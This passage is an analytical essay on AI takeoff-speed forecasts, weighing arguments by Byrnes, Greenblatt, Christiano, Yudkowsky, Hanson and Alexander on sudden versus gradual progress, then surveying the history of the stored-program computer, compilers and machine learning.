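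If he is right, progress could be extremely sudden. He guesses that getting from the first impressive system of the new kind to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He thinks this would take two years or less, and that a single gaming graphics chip might be enough to train a human-level system. He expects the new algorithm itself to be "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

The 0 to 30 figure is based on the role of imitation in LLMs. They became useful early because learning to reproduce human text gave them human knowledge without their having to work it out. A brain-like system would have no such head start, so LLMs would outperform it at everything until it could figure things out for itself. By then, Byrnes argues, its developers would have removed every obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical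 language created one together, and Byrnes doubts that an LLM trained without any grammatical language would do the same.

Much of this is weaker than it looks. The genome limits the size of the brain's design only loosely. It has roughly 3 billion letters at two bits each, which comes to about 750 megabytes. If only 1% of that described how the brain learns, the description would still be as long as a computer program of nearly 200,000 lines. The cortex might also resemble methods AI researchers already have, in which case it is evidence that learning algorithms can be powerful but little evidence about undiscovered ones. Byrnes offers the 0 to 30 figure as a guess, without a calculation.

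### The reply from Greenblatt

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a long response that even a completely different method would probably arrive in stages. His argument didn't depend on a belief that LLMs will reach superintelligence.

He wrote that a weaker version of the new method would come first, because researchers would not find the most efficient form straight away. They could combine it with LLMs and let it learn from human text as well as from experience. Early versions would also need far more computing power than later ones, so a company with a huge data centre would get useful results well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He expected a gap of more than a year, during which the data-centre system could automate big parts of AI research.

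He also argued that a simple algorithm need not be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of how modern LLMs work, yet getting from the idea to current systems took years of research.

Both men used Go as evidence. Byrnes's model for the new method was AlphaZero, which learned from scratch by playing against itself. He argued that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes very little. Greenblatt checked this against the training record of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go in the same way. Between hours 15 and 40 of one run, it went from roughly the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best. So a little less than three times the computing raised its skill by about 1.9 standard deviations, a measure of how widely human players differ.

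The figure is too favorable to the program, because progress measured partway through a run can look faster than progress across a series of separately designed systems. Greenblatt settled on a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing. He estimates that a skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5. At 3 standard deviations per tenfold increase, closing that gap of 5.5 would take about 70 times as much computing, and his own range was 30 to 300 times. Companies can manage increases of that size, but they usually need time and money.

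Progress in LLMs has been slower than in Go. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt (2025) compares models on exams with a known spread of human scores. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He found similar gains between OpenAI's reasoning models on programming contests, and estimated a gain of about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute, with large error bars. In his reply to Byrnes, he used 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase for systems that already match top humans. At that rate, going 3 standard deviations beyond the best person would take roughly 300 times the effective compute.

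Byrnes answered that today's LLMs correspond to the older Go programs, which played fairly well before AlphaGo overtook them. Greenblatt accepted the comparison but pointed out that it undermines Byrnes's forecast that a small team with little hardware would develop the new method in a world much like the present one. If the comparison holds, LLMs will automate a substantial part of human work before the new method arrives, and the new method will then need a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best humans.

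Byrnes also thought mixing in imitation would hold the new method back. He pictured a person with a device in her head that made her repeat whatever she heard, and expected it to get in the way of her understanding. Greenblatt replied that LLMs do more than repeat. Training on random public code, for instance, makes them better at many other things.

Another participant argued that evolution keeps only changes that help at the time, so the brain must consist of many separately useful improvements, and researchers should be able to benefit from them one by one. Someone else replied that people who copy a finished machine may not benefit from each step. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

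Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree less about speed than their rhetoric suggests. Byrnes expects at most two years between the first impressive results and superintelligence. Greenblatt expects roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. They disagree more sharply about how much warning people will get and whether a small group could build superintelligence alone. Greenblatt has the stronger argument on those points, because Byrnes's position depends on early versions being useless even when combined with existing systems, and adding search to language models is a recent example of such a combination being useful.

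### From apes to humans

An older argument for a sudden change compares humans with apes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, developed it at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two species separated only a few million years ago, a short time for evolution. Yet humans have built spacecraft that reached the moon, which are far more complex than the sticks chimpanzees use to catch termites. A modest change in the brain seems to have produced an enormous change in abilities, so a modest improvement to an AI system might also greatly increase what it can do.

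Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that chimpanzees are bad at technology partly because evolution selected them for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for technology or science. A quality tends to improve smoothly when a process keeps working to improve it, but can change abruptly otherwise. AI companies try to make every model more useful than the last, so usefulness should rise more steadily than it did between apes and humans.

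The invented mail company shows the same effect. It had trained its filter only on English mail, and the filter's results improved sharply as soon as an engineer worked on mail in other languages.

This is a good reply to the claim about speed, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's other use of the comparison. A small genetic change did produce a brain that could learn physics, whatever evolution was selecting for. The brain alone didn't produce physics, though, because people with modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and later achievements depended on knowledge passed down from earlier generations. An AI system trained on human writing already has much of that knowledge, so better learning might add less to it than it added to the first humans. It might also add more, if the system could use all of that knowledge at once.

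Christiano's reply implies steady progress only in the qualities that developers are trying to improve, though he may not have intended this. Chollet complained in 2019 that researchers were rewarding skill at known tasks and paying almost no attention to how well systems handled new ones. If he was right, that ability, like technology among apes, was not being optimized for, and a jump in it would be unsurprising once developers began to aim for it. Now that they do, the same reasoning favours smaller steps.

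### Adaptation without generality

Chollet and Byrnes both treat human intelligence as the best example of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) disagree in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Their coauthors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of the idea that LLMs will lead to human-level intelligence. They argue that people are specialists in whatever mattered to their ancestors' survival, and seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they cannot do.

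They too use chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, but an ordinary programmer can now build a program that beats him easily. They conclude that he is bad at chess by any standard except the human one. Chollet had given a similar example from route planning. People are remarkably good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule. The rule is to go to the farthest remaining point each time.

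Goldfeder and colleagues would therefore replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They think any fixed list of tests will be incomplete because the number of possible skills is unlimited.

Goldfeder and colleagues report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. Both say the argument rests on confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so a person can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but most possible problems interest nobody, and a system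 that could learn every job people do would be general in the sense forecasters use.

Their case for specialised systems has a similar weakness. It relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. Chollet also cites the theorem, but adds that the problems people face are a small and highly structured selection. A method can be better than its rivals on all of those without contradicting the theorem. The more practical argument is that a system that has to both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry will probably do each less well than a specialist with the same resources, unless it contains specialists of its own.

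The new definition is close to Chollet's, as they acknowledge, but they reject his use of the word "general" and his advice to measure progress against human intelligence. They don't discuss a further difference, which is that speed and efficiency can rank systems differently. Suppose filter B runs on a computer so fast that it gets through its 2,200 bits of experience in a minute, while filter A takes an hour to get through its 400. B then adapts faster, although A learns more efficiently. Speed is more important if a simulator can supply unlimited practice, as in Go, but people would prefer A when each example is a failed drug trial or a car crash.

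Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, so two researchers could apply the measure to different tasks and reach different results. But the basic idea makes the argument about missing capabilities testable. If a new kind of learner appeared, it should need far less time or far fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar task than the systems before it, even if it scored about the same on familiar tasks.

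## The view that new methods arrive gradually and join the trend

A system that learned unfamiliar tasks from far fewer examples would be new. The third camp expects its first version to be mediocre and later versions to improve at roughly the pace of earlier AI systems. Greenblatt used this reasoning against Byrnes's case for a sudden break. The general argument is older and comes mainly from Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson.

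### A slightly worse version comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) starts from the idea that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Christiano infers that someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. He thinks it would be almost as useful, so it would transform the economy before the better one existed.

Competition makes this likely. Suppose a company can raise $2 billion to train a system capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, somebody would almost certainly have gained by spending $1 billion on a system that could transform the world without taking it over, because they would have had six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies six months before that. If people take each profitable step as soon as they can afford it, no huge improvement is left for anyone to make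 all at once.

Christiano also made a measurable prediction, which he and Yudkowsky debated in September 2021. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the 3 to 4% he gave as the rate in 2021, output would double in about 20 years.

This is usually called a "slow takeoff", but the world economy would grow faster than it ever has. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines discontinuous progress as a sudden step in what AI can do or in how fast it improves, and distinguishes this from fast progress, which can follow a smooth curve. In one of Christiano's examples, AI doubles the speed of all AI research, then doubles it again after six months and again after another three. If the intervals keep halving, all the later doublings happen within a year of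 the first.

The argument for gradual progress works best where many people are already competing, can tell which improvements would be profitable, and can sell something that is nearly good enough. Christiano accepts that big improvements are easier to make in areas where people have spent little money.

### Many small contributions

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argues that even a brilliant idea might not produce a jump in performance. Big insights usually need many small matching ones before they work well, he says, so performance rises gradually as people find the smaller ones. His example is the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, where even the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He thinks intelligence works the same way because it consists of many tools, each useful for a limited range of problems.

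Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large pieces, and lumpiness makes a big difference to forecasts. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it needs only one insight, which could come in any year, the chance of getting it next year is about 1 in 200. Suppose instead that it needs 100 pieces of work, done one after another, each taking two years on average and as unpredictable as the single insight. The average is still 200 years, but quick pieces mostly offset slow ones, so the standard deviation is only 20 years and the chance of finishing next year is practically zero.

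As evidence that research isn't very lumpy, Hanson points out that the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and that the pattern is much the same in every field. This is weak evidence about performance, because a pattern that barely differs between fields may reflect how academics cite each other. Hanson also allows that fields might differ in some more fundamental way. Records of what machines could do are more relevant, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a low base rate for large jumps in technology.

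Hanson's own forecast is harder to defend. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that GPT-3, an early large language model, had already refuted Hanson's expectation that abilities would have to come one by one. It had picked up a wide range of them from a single kind of training. One could reply that many pieces were still necessary, since the training text contained small contributions from millions of people. But a single process can collect those pieces very quickly, so needing many of them no longer implies a long wait.

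### Yudkowsky's objections

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Christiano's essay as reviving some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. Yudkowsky thought Christiano had repeated Hanson's main mistake, which was to treat smooth progress as the default and then ask whether any exception was certain.

He objected most strongly to the inference that similar technologies have similar effects. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't just slower aeroplanes. He also couldn't think of a cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

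Self-improvement could produce the same effect. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next and a small difference in the rate determines whether the pile dies out or explodes. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, about 0.005% of the original number remain after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start.

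Christiano replied that human researchers already improve AI every year, and that AI's contribution will add to theirs. AI should therefore overtake them once it can improve AI about as fast as they do, long before it can double its own abilities in ten seconds.

The pile comparison also depends on how long a generation lasts. At 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 693 generations, which takes almost no time if a generation lasts a small fraction of a second. If each generation of AI systems took a month to build, the same doubling would take 58 years. So crossing the threshold produces a sudden change only if the improvement per generation is large or the generations are short.

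Yudkowsky had a better case about where people invest. They can invest heavily in a field overall but very little in the part that turns out to matter. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", things that people could find out but that few yet know. At the time of the first atomic pile, governments were spending huge sums on military research but very little on piles. DeepMind built AlphaGo with a team that Yudkowsky put at about 15 people, while other companies spent billions on other software.

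Christiano answered that AlphaGo shows what happens when a large lab enters a field that mostly individual programmers had worked on. Even then, he thought, the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AGI was close, and he thought the decisive technology would probably be useful for some of their other work. This is plausible if that technology extends current language models, but less convincing if it is a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects, because spending on language models might do little to develop such an algorithm.

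The two also discussed scaling curves, graphs that show how a model's errors fall as it gets bigger. Christiano asked whether these curves would look different as AI approached general intelligence. Yudkowsky asked whether they had jumped when researchers introduced the transformer. Christiano didn't think so, though he had only one good graph in mind. If he was right, the transformer joined an existing trend.

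Yudkowsky could accept that and still expect trouble. He said a dangerous new method might make little difference on existing tasks at first, then improve much faster on tasks few people were measuring.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction that would separate their views early enough to matter. Their closest attempt concerned Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI. Christiano expected its usefulness to rise smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected various jumps. Karpathy's "stark transition" in late 2025 sounds more like a jump, though it is one user's impression.

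Later in 2021 they did disagree about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance of happening by the end of 2025. Christiano's estimate was below 4%, and he later raised it to 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. That counts in Yudkowsky's favour on speed, because he had thought it two to four times as likely as Christiano had. But a Google DeepMind system had missed gold by one point the year before, which is the kind of slightly worse earlier version that Christiano's theory predicts.

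### When the next method might arrive

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander argues that AGI need not be far away even if language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. Some sceptics take those two claims to show that it must be far away.

He lists the main advances behind today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason step by step in 2024. He asks how many of these advances AGI will share with today's models. Most prominent sceptics think the field went wrong with language models, not earlier. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

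To estimate the wait for another advance of that size, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has gone on for t years will probably go on for about t more. He gives only the results, but the calculation is short. Suppose the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait will be longer than w years only if the whole gap is longer than t + w, which means that the share already passed is less than t/(t + w). So

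chance of waiting more than w years = t / (t + w)

The formula equals one half when w = t, so the median wait equals the time since the last advance. It equals three quarters when w = t/3, so there is a 25% chance that the advance will have come by then. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait is nine years and the 25th percentile is three. For deep learning, they are 16 years and about five.

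| Last advance of the required size | Years before 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

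Alexander points out that people who expect language models to become AGI think this will take about the same three to five years. Anyone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough as big as the transformer or deep learning should therefore still see a substantial chance of AGI soon. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody needs to worry yet. But the same formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another transformer, or more than 48 for another deep learning, so the need for a new method could still delay AGI by decades.

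These estimates also rest on a single unfinished interval and leave out everything else known about the field. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, the formula would have given only about a 2% chance of another major advance within a year, and by Alexander's list one came in 2010. In 1968 it would have given an even chance of an advance within a year, but the next one took 42 years. Because the formula treats the present as a random moment in the gap between advances, it will do badly near the beginning and end of any long gap, and nobody knows where in the gap 2026 falls.

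The choice of advances matters even more. The median ranges from two years to 59, depending on which row of the table someone thinks is the right comparison. Alexander also leaves out backpropagation, the efficient way to calculate how each weight in a network should change, which became widely known in 1986. Adding it would split his longest gap roughly in half. People probably remember recent advances in more detail than old ones, which would make progress seem to speed up even if it hadn't. The formula also covers the wait for only one advance, while AGI might need several.

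Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the formula suggests. New ideas may get harder to find, but he says growing numbers of researchers usually make up for this, and AI's workforce has grown unusually fast. His own list has one gap of 43 years and others of seven, five and two, so it is poor evidence that advances normally come at a constant rate. The growth in researchers and computing since 2010 is better evidence that the next gap will be shorter than 43 years.

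He also expects little delay between inventing a new method and using it fully. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that time to building up computing power, which companies now have. Greenblatt's doubts apply here, since a simple idea can still need years of refinement before more computing power helps much.

### Where the trend would resume

Alexander also expects the leading labs to avoid the risk of building on something else as long as bigger language models keep getting better. If the improvement stops, he thinks they will spend a few months trying ideas already available until one works, and progress will then continue at the same rate from where language models stalled. If he is right, forecasters can extrapolate from language models even if language models never become AGI.

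Part of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose language models score 60 on some test and gain 2 points a year, while a rival method scores 40 and gains 10. The rival catches up after two and a half years, when both score 65. The best score doesn't jump, because the rival has no effect on it until it catches up, but from then on it rises five times as fast. A new method can therefore speed up progress without causing a sudden jump. To conclude that the old pace will continue, Alexander has to assume that the pace depends mainly on growth in resources such as computing power, whatever the method.

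In this example, someone also spent two and a half years improving the rival while it was worse than language models, which Alexander expects the leading labs not to do. If nobody else does it either, the new method could be badly underdeveloped when the labs need it, and the stall could last much longer than a few months. Or a lab could suddenly give a thousand times more computing power to a neglected method that was better than anyone realised. Christiano's argument for smooth progress doesn't cover that case. He told Yudkowsky that he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

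Labs may be less cautious than Alexander thinks. They adopted step-by-step reasoning in 2024, although more computing for initial training still helps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But labs could add reasoning to existing models at little cost, so its adoption is weak evidence about whether a company would replace those models.

The clearest evidence against Alexander would be a long stall, in which language models stopped improving and the best systems then made little progress for several years despite serious attempts to find a replacement. His estimate of a few months of confusion would then have been far too optimistic. Evidence against Christiano's theory would be a new method that started far behind and within months moved several years ahead of the trend on something that many well-funded companies were already trying to improve. Christiano suggested an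 economic version of this test. If AI could transform the world without warning, he would also expect products earning $100 billion a year to appear out of nowhere. Yudkowsky disagreed that the absence of such products would be reassuring, because regulation could keep a powerful prototype off the market.

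## How historians of computing describe breaks

Alexander's estimate of the wait for a new method depends on which past advances he counts. Historians of computing have had a similar argument about the stored-program computer, which nearly all of them regard as the most important dividing line in their subject. Their findings also help us understand two later changes in how people make software: the compilers that programmers in the 1950s called "automatic programming", and machine learning.

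### The stored program

ENIAC, a room-sized electronic computer that began work in the United States at the end of 1945, had no program in the modern sense. *Programming the ENIAC* (Shustek, 2016) describes it as a collection of separate units that people rewired for each problem. Someone ran a wire between the adder and the multiplier to make a multiplication follow an addition. Later machines kept coded instructions in memory and carried them out one after another, so people could change the program by loading different instructions.

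The stored program looks like a clear break in both product and process. When the historian Doron Swade asked other historians and computing pioneers why it mattered, they all agreed that it defined the modern computer but gave different reasons. In *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014) set out to explain the disagreement.

Historians treat the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* as the source of the stored-program idea. This plan for ENIAC's successor circulated in 1945 under the name of the mathematician John von Neumann. The word "program" doesn't occur in it. Von Neumann tentatively suggested keeping instructions and data in one memory to simplify the machine, because he expected his problems to need a huge memory for data and very little for instructions. J. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's designers, also gave practical reasons in a 1946 lecture.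 Operators would no longer have to plug in cables, and designers would no longer have to guess how much memory to reserve for instructions, because users could divide it as they liked.

Haigh and colleagues find three sets of ideas in the report. The most enduring, in their view, is a way of writing programs that they call the modern code paradigm. In this paradigm, a program is a single sequence of instructions, each specifying one of a small number of basic operations. The machine carries them out automatically and in order, except when an instruction makes it jump to another point in the program. The address an instruction acts on can change as the program runs.

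Another set concerns the machine's layout, which separates memory from control and arithmetic and allows only one operation at a time. The rest concerns hardware. Von Neumann wanted electronic parts throughout, binary numbers, new kinds of memory and as little duplicate equipment as possible. Many builders cared most about this part, because vacuum tubes were bulky and unreliable. ENIAC had almost 18,000 of them and used 11,000 for a memory that held 200 digits. EDSAC, a computer at Cambridge University that followed the new design, had about 3,000.

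Builders in the 1940s could adopt some of these ideas without the others. The British ARC used the new code and layout, but with electromechanical relays. Alan Turing's design for another British machine, the ACE, borrowed much of the layout and the hardware ideas but had an unusual instruction format. Most computers of the mid-1950s combined all three sets of ideas, but later computers did not keep them all. Transistors soon replaced the tubes, and parallel processing and other innovations gradually changed the layout. Processors still run code of broadly the kind that von Neumann described.

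Even the phrase "stored program" came later, and Haigh and colleagues could not find it in any publication of the 1940s. They traced it to an internal IBM proposal of 1949, by a team building an experimental computer around an existing calculator. The calculator already had a plugboard for up to 60 wired instructions, so the team needed a different name for the longer programs in the electronic memory. The phrase had some use in the 1950s, then became unnecessary because every digital computer stored its programs in memory. Historians revived it in the 1970s to distinguish early machines from one another.

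### When a document becomes a paradigm

In discussions of AI, "paradigm" often means any dominant method. Haigh and colleagues use it more precisely, following Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. For Kuhn, the most basic kind of paradigm is a particular technical achievement that others take as their model. It may be clumsy or incomplete at first, and those who extend it may change it almost beyond recognition. For example, later students learned Newton's laws of motion in a form Newton would have found unfamiliar.

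In 1945, the *First Draft* described a machine that nobody had built. By this definition, it became a paradigm only over roughly the next ten years, as engineers built computers on its model, discarded some of its ideas and added others. A reader in 1945 could have judged whether the design was good, but not whether it would become a paradigm, because that depended on what other people did with it later.

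The date of the first working machine is also hard to settle. Engineers began converting ENIAC in July 1947 so that it could follow coded instructions, which they set on banks of ten-position switches. There are at least four candidates for the moment when the new kind of computing began:

| Machine | First run | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, converted | 12 April 1948 | Ran an 840-instruction program that simulated neutrons in nuclear fission | The machine could not alter the instructions on the switches |
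| ARC | 12 May 1948, by its designer's account | Used the new code and layout | Relays, so not electronic |
| Manchester Baby | 21 June 1948 | Electronic, with program and data in the same memory | Ran only small tests, the first of them 17 lines long |
| EDSAC | 6 May 1949 | Powerful enough for regular scientific work | More than a year after ENIAC's conversion |

The Baby's first program took 52 minutes to find the largest proper factor of 2¹⁸, which was already known, while ENIAC's gave its users answers they did not have. Shustek argues that the converted ENIAC should count as a modern computer, because many small processors today also keep their programs in memory they cannot change. He repeats the historian Michael Williams's remark that anything can be a first if you put enough adjectives in front of the noun, and adds that readers are free to choose other criteria.

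Historians can leave the date of the stored program open because they broadly agree on what each machine did. The date matters more to forecasters who treat breaks as points on a timeline. They could date the stored program to the 1945 report, to any of four machines, or to the mid-1950s, when the whole package became standard. In 1960, Alexander's formula would have given a median wait of between about five and 15 years for another such advance, depending on the date chosen.

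### Programs that changed their own instructions

John Mauchly, who designed ENIAC with Eckert, said at a Harvard symposium in January 1947 that the new machines would gain great power from the ability to use one instruction to modify another.

Mauchly wanted to relieve people of the burden of writing out every variation of an instruction by hand. For example, a program that adds up the numbers in memory locations 1 to 100 might need 100 separate instructions, one for each location, if it couldn't modify itself. With self-modification, the programmer writes one "add" instruction and another that increases the address in it by 1, and the machine repeats the pair until it reaches location 100. If each instruction took up one word of memory, the long version would have filled 40% of the 250-word memory in IBM's experimental computer.

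Von Neumann's design relied on programs changing their own instructions to repeat steps and to choose between them, but he limited those changes. A marker in each memory word showed whether the word held data or an instruction, and a program could overwrite only the address in an instruction, so it could not turn an addition into a subtraction.

Haigh (2013), in *'Stored Program Concept' Considered Harmful*, explains how this modest convenience came to seem fundamental. From the late 1950s, theorists increasingly described the computer as a real version of Turing's universal machine, an imaginary device from a 1936 paper that can imitate any other computing machine. On this view, the main benefit of the stored program was that a computer could treat its instructions as data and rewrite them. People building computers in the 1940s hardly ever mentioned Turing's theory.

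Programmers came to use self-modification less. Computers gained special instructions for conditional jumps, and the Manchester Mark 1 introduced a register that could adjust addresses without changing the program. These additions made programs shorter, faster and easier to correct. Programmers eventually regarded self-modifying code as bad practice. It remained useful mainly in software that manages other software, such as a loader that copies a program into memory.

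The programs Mauchly described in 1947 could alter their own code, but only in ways their authors had planned. The self-revising spam filter imagined earlier would choose its own changes. A program's ability to alter its own code is therefore very weak evidence that it can improve itself in this way.

### "Automatic programming"

By the mid-1950s, according to Haigh and colleagues, it was already becoming unusual for people to write machine code directly. Computers were doing more of the work of preparing programs, which von Neumann had not anticipated in 1945.

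Grace Hopper, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand, had produced an early example by 1952. A programmer gave her A-0 system a list of codes for ready-made routines and the data each should use. The system fetched the routines from tape and joined them into a program. Hopper called the system a compiler, though it did much less than later compilers, which translate programs written in full programming languages.

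IBM released FORTRAN in 1957. John Backus and his team had designed it so that scientists could write formulas in something close to ordinary algebra, and in 1954 they predicted that it would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. In a 1957 paper on the system, they described a programmer who wrote a job in four hours using 47 FORTRAN statements. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first version gave wrong results, but he found and rewrote the faulty statement and got the right ones. He guessed that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, plus time for debugging.

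Nobody had written those 1,000 instructions, so FORTRAN had automated what people then called coding. But the programmer still had to decide every step of the calculation and debug the program. People soon used "programming" for the work that remained. The computer scientist David Parnas later observed that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was presently available".

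*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) quotes this remark in a broader argument about software productivity. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, divided software development into two parts. The essential part is designing the concepts, including what data the program uses, how its pieces relate and what it should do. The accidental part is expressing that design in a form a machine can run. He predicted that no single development in the following decade would improve productivity, reliability or simplicity tenfold.

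His reasoning involves a little arithmetic. If an invention removes some share of the work and leaves everything else as it was, then

gain in productivity = 1 / (1 − share of the work removed)

Brooks wrote that most observers credited high-level languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, which would mean they had removed at least 80% of the work. A further tenfold gain would require 90% of the remaining work to be also accidental, and Brooks doubted that it was. If only half of it was, removing that half would only double productivity.

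The arithmetic is sound, but the forecast also depends on people continuing to do the essential work. With ordinary compilers they do, because a compiler translates a design and can't supply a missing one. Parnas argued that in most so-called automatic programming, the programmer still had to give the method of solution and could not simply state the problem.

Brooks allowed exceptions for sorting and some differential equations, where people could describe a problem with a few numbers and let the system select a method from a library. This worked because the problems were easy to describe, there were many known methods, and experts had worked out rules for choosing among them. Brooks found it hard to imagine extending the approach to ordinary software.

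Machine learning extended it without meeting all of those conditions. Graham's second spam filter, for example, learned which words distinguished spam from legitimate mail. Brooks would have counted that work as essential, so learned software is more than another higher-level language, at least on tasks where people can supply good examples.

Prompts are harder to classify. A prompt that lists steps for a language model to follow looks just like the higher-level language in Parnas's joke, with English in place of FORTRAN, but a prompt that specifies only the result leaves the model to find a method. In both cases, the user must still know what they want. Brooks thought that deciding precisely what to build was the hardest part of building software, and that clients usually couldn't do it until they had tried an early version. When programs take less work to produce, clients can more easily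 try several versions, so automation could help with this decision even if people still make it.

### Rules as input, rules as result

Machine learning was already under way when FORTRAN appeared. In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that improved by playing against a copy of itself. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each position with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had written, adjusted their weights as it played, and replaced the ones that contributed little. He reported that eight to ten hours of play were enough for a computer to learn to beat its programmer.

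*Neurons Spike Back* (2018), by the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, offers a simple way to describe what such programs changed. People give one kind of machine rules and data, and it produces results. They give an "inductive machine" data and the results they want, and it produces the rules. Graham's word probabilities were an output of this second kind of machine, whereas SpamAssassin's original rules were an input to the first.

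Samuel's program fits neither category fully, since he wrote the features and the search while the machine found the weights. Cardon and colleagues mention it only briefly, as one of the closed games that early AI researchers used as simplified worlds. Other writers treat it as a founding example of machine learning, and both descriptions are fair.

Their history is mainly about a long rivalry. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network, the Perceptron, between 1957 and 1961. Its hardware version had 400 light sensors, and electric motors adjusted its weights as it learned. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected to have, within about a year, a machine that could recognise its surroundings without human training.

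Most of the researchers who founded AI as a field in 1956 preferred to program rules for manipulating symbols. Between 1964 and 1974, small groups from this camp at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research funding from the US Air Force and ARPA, the US defence research agency. In 1969 two leaders of the camp, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, published a mathematical critique of a simple form of the Perceptron, and support for neural networks collapsed. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, for example, used 600 rules to diagnose blood infections. The market for expert systems also collapsed, as they proved complex, expensive and limited.

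Neural networks had meanwhile revived. In 1986 researchers popularised backpropagation, and by 1989 Yann LeCun had trained a network to read handwritten zip codes. But from about 1995 to 2007, conferences often rejected papers on neural networks, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would reach the lowest possible error. Training is like walking downhill on a landscape where height represents error. Support-vector machines, the favoured method at the time, have a landscape with a single valley, so the walk always ends at the lowest point. A neural network's landscape has many valleys, and training may not end in the deepest. LeCun replied that if something works without a theoretical guarantee, the theory is at fault.

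The dispute ended once researchers had far more data and computing power and could judge methods by comparing their predictions. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues about the 2012 contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. He recalled that the leading conventional systems had error rates of about 27%, while a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group had an error rate of 17%. When someone asked LeCun whether the winning network was fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, he replied that they were exactly the same.

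That was an exaggeration, since the 2012 network was much bigger and used newer techniques. But the basic method was more than 20 years old when the field recognised its importance. The account also leans towards the winners, because the interviews are with three French researchers who took part in the revival and naturally remember years of ridicule followed by a dramatic victory.

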